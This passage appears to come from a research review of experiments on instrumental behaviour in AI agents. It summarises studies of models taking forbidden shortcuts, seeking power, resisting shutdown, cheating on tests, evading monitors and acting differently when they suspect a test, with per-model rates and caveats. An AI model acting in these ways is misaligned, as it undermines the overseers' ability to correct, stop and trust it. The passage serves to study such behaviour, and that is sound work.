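In the main experiment of *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. Together they account for 57 of the 86 runs in which a model took it. The other eight models took it in 2.2 per cent of their combined runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. All ten had the same tools, tasks and rules, so the difference must come from the models or from how each model worked with the software that ran it. A model's history matters here much as a strain's history did in the bacterial replays.

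The difference between the two groups was 14.8 percentage points. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recalculated it many times from random selections of the tasks and models, to see how much it depended on which ones were included. In 95 per cent of the recalculations, it lay between 3.4 and 28.4 points, so its direction is fairly secure but its size is uncertain. Three tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. One company developed both Gemini models, so they may count as one origin of the behaviour rather than two.

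Two models can also get similar scores for different reasons. In SysAdmin, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of apparent power-seeking, at 5.56 per cent after correcting for the judge's errors. When Azarm and colleagues read the records, many of these cases looked like mistakes. The model saw a list of upcoming tasks, guessed from their names what they involved, and started on them without being asked. An observer who saw only the extra activity might have thought the model was trying to gain more control.

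Researchers can also compare one model with earlier versions of itself, much as Blount, Borland and Lenski restarted bacteria from frozen samples. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson did this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), using OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers had released versions from many stages of its training. They asked 16 of these versions the same 76 questions about matters such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another model judged whether each answer showed instrumental reasoning of this kind.

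The share of such answers was 25.0 per cent after the model had trained on example answers and 38.2 per cent after it had trained on preferences between answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check, such as maths and coding. The share reached 46.1 per cent early in this stage and then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. Compared with the first copy, the final one lost 13 instrumental answers and gained 3. A larger version of the model also ended lower, at 22.4 per cent compared with 35.5.

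Training a model to succeed at tasks therefore did not make it steadily more likely to give such answers, although one might expect it to if instrumental reasoning came with the pursuit of any goal. But Alparslan and colleagues scored the model's written answers, not its actions. A second judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak, so the height of the peak is uncertain. The fall may also be specific to training on short problems, which give a model little reason to gather resources or stay in operation.

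When several models behave alike, they may have learned the behavior from the same human writing. Masumori and Ikegami offer this explanation for their agents' attempts to survive. Fortune (2026) reports a similar suggestion about University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running, and did so more often when they had information that other models existed. Saving another model would seldom help a model with its own task, so a habit learned from people is at least as plausible an explanation as instrumental reasoning.

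### Role-play and awareness of being tested

Language models can play characters, so a prompt about dying agents or a machine facing its end may lead a model to write what such a character would do. This is a serious problem for the survival simulations, where one added sentence changed the results so much, and a smaller one for *Instrumental Choices*, which avoids dramatic prompts and leaves the agent to find the obstacle in files and tools. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe a March 2026 study by Mia Hopman and colleagues that also used realistic settings to study self-preservation, resource acquisition and the protection of goals. It found low rates too, but they were highly sensitive to short additions to the prompt that encouraged the model to act on its own initiative. These rates are not comparable with the 5.1 per cent, because the study looked for models secretly pursuing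 goals that nobody had assigned.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the written output of all 1,680 runs and found 11 in which the model clearly suspected a test. The model took no shortcut in ten of these. In one of the 11, a Gemini model wrote that breaking the rules would make it fail an alignment test. A model may suspect a test without writing this down, so 11 is a minimum.

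Biyani and colleagues asked two other models how likely each record was to come from a test. The average answer was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for the developer sessions. The last figure is close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave to records of real use. Recognisable tests did not always produce better behaviour, since the models being studied complied least on Terminal-Bench. But the three settings also differ in their tasks and software, so this comparison cannot show how much awareness of being tested matters.

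### Whether low rates would last

Even if an agent ignores only 0.3 per cent of requests to stop, a company that sends a thousand requests should expect about three failures. It is harder to know whether the rates would stay low as the tasks became longer, the models more capable and the opportunities larger.

Some evidence suggests that longer tasks increase power-seeking. In SysAdmin, the judge found power-seeking in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. The pattern held when Azarm and colleagues compared runs of the same task, so it isn't explained only by some tasks being both harder and more tempting. However, it was clear only in some models, and in Gemini 2.5 Pro it may reflect growing confusion over time. Agents that struggle take more steps and also run out of permitted options, so the effect of length may partly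 be the effect of a blocked route, as in *Instrumental Choices*. No task in SysAdmin allowed more than 25 steps, and an agent that works for weeks could meet many more obstacles.

Greater ability could make an agent either less or more likely to take shortcuts. A more capable agent can succeed more often by the approved route, so it has less to gain from a shortcut, but it can also find shortcuts that a weaker agent would miss. Grok 4 Fast never cheated on SysAdmin's tests, apparently because it gave up on difficult tasks after four or five attempts and never looked at how the tests worked. Its good record would be weak evidence of how a more persistent successor would behave.

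Comparisons between models show no simple trend. The most capable models resisted most in Schlatter's maths test, while in ShutdownMod GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 had some of the lowest rates once they could check the request. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, measured the motives, capabilities and ability to evade monitoring of 13 models. They then counted how often a model completed a harmful aim without the monitor noticing in 400 simulated cases. Gemini 3 Pro did this more often than GPT-5.2 although their capabilities were similar, so capability alone did not predict the failures.

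Huang and colleagues also compared versions of the same Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning improved the models' capabilities but raised their scores for misaligned motives, a category that includes curiosity and flattery as well as self-preservation and power-seeking. This tests the effect of ability better than comparing models from different companies, because the versions share most of their history. But it covers only one family of models, and the OLMo results show that a different change, further training on checkable problems, can lower a related score.

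The opportunities in all these experiments are tiny compared with those in Bostrom's argument. An agent can gain 500 credits, a few more hours on a machine or the chance to finish some maths problems, but nothing like the near-absolute power that Tarsney thinks would make behaviour more predictable. A model that passes up 500 credits may have a firm disposition to follow rules, or it may have too little to gain. ShutdownMod's agents respond to a request that has already arrived, so the experiment also leaves out an important opportunity, which is to persuade operators never to send one. An agent that would do this given the chance could still get a perfect score.

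The experiments also don't test a main prediction of the earlier sections, that an agent that values survival only as a means should resist less when a successor will finish its work. The cancelled tasks in ShutdownMod come closest to a test, but they remove the goal instead of passing it to another agent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda told their models about a replacement, but only after instructions had removed the resistance. A direct test would interrupt the same model partway through the same task and vary only whether another agent takes over.
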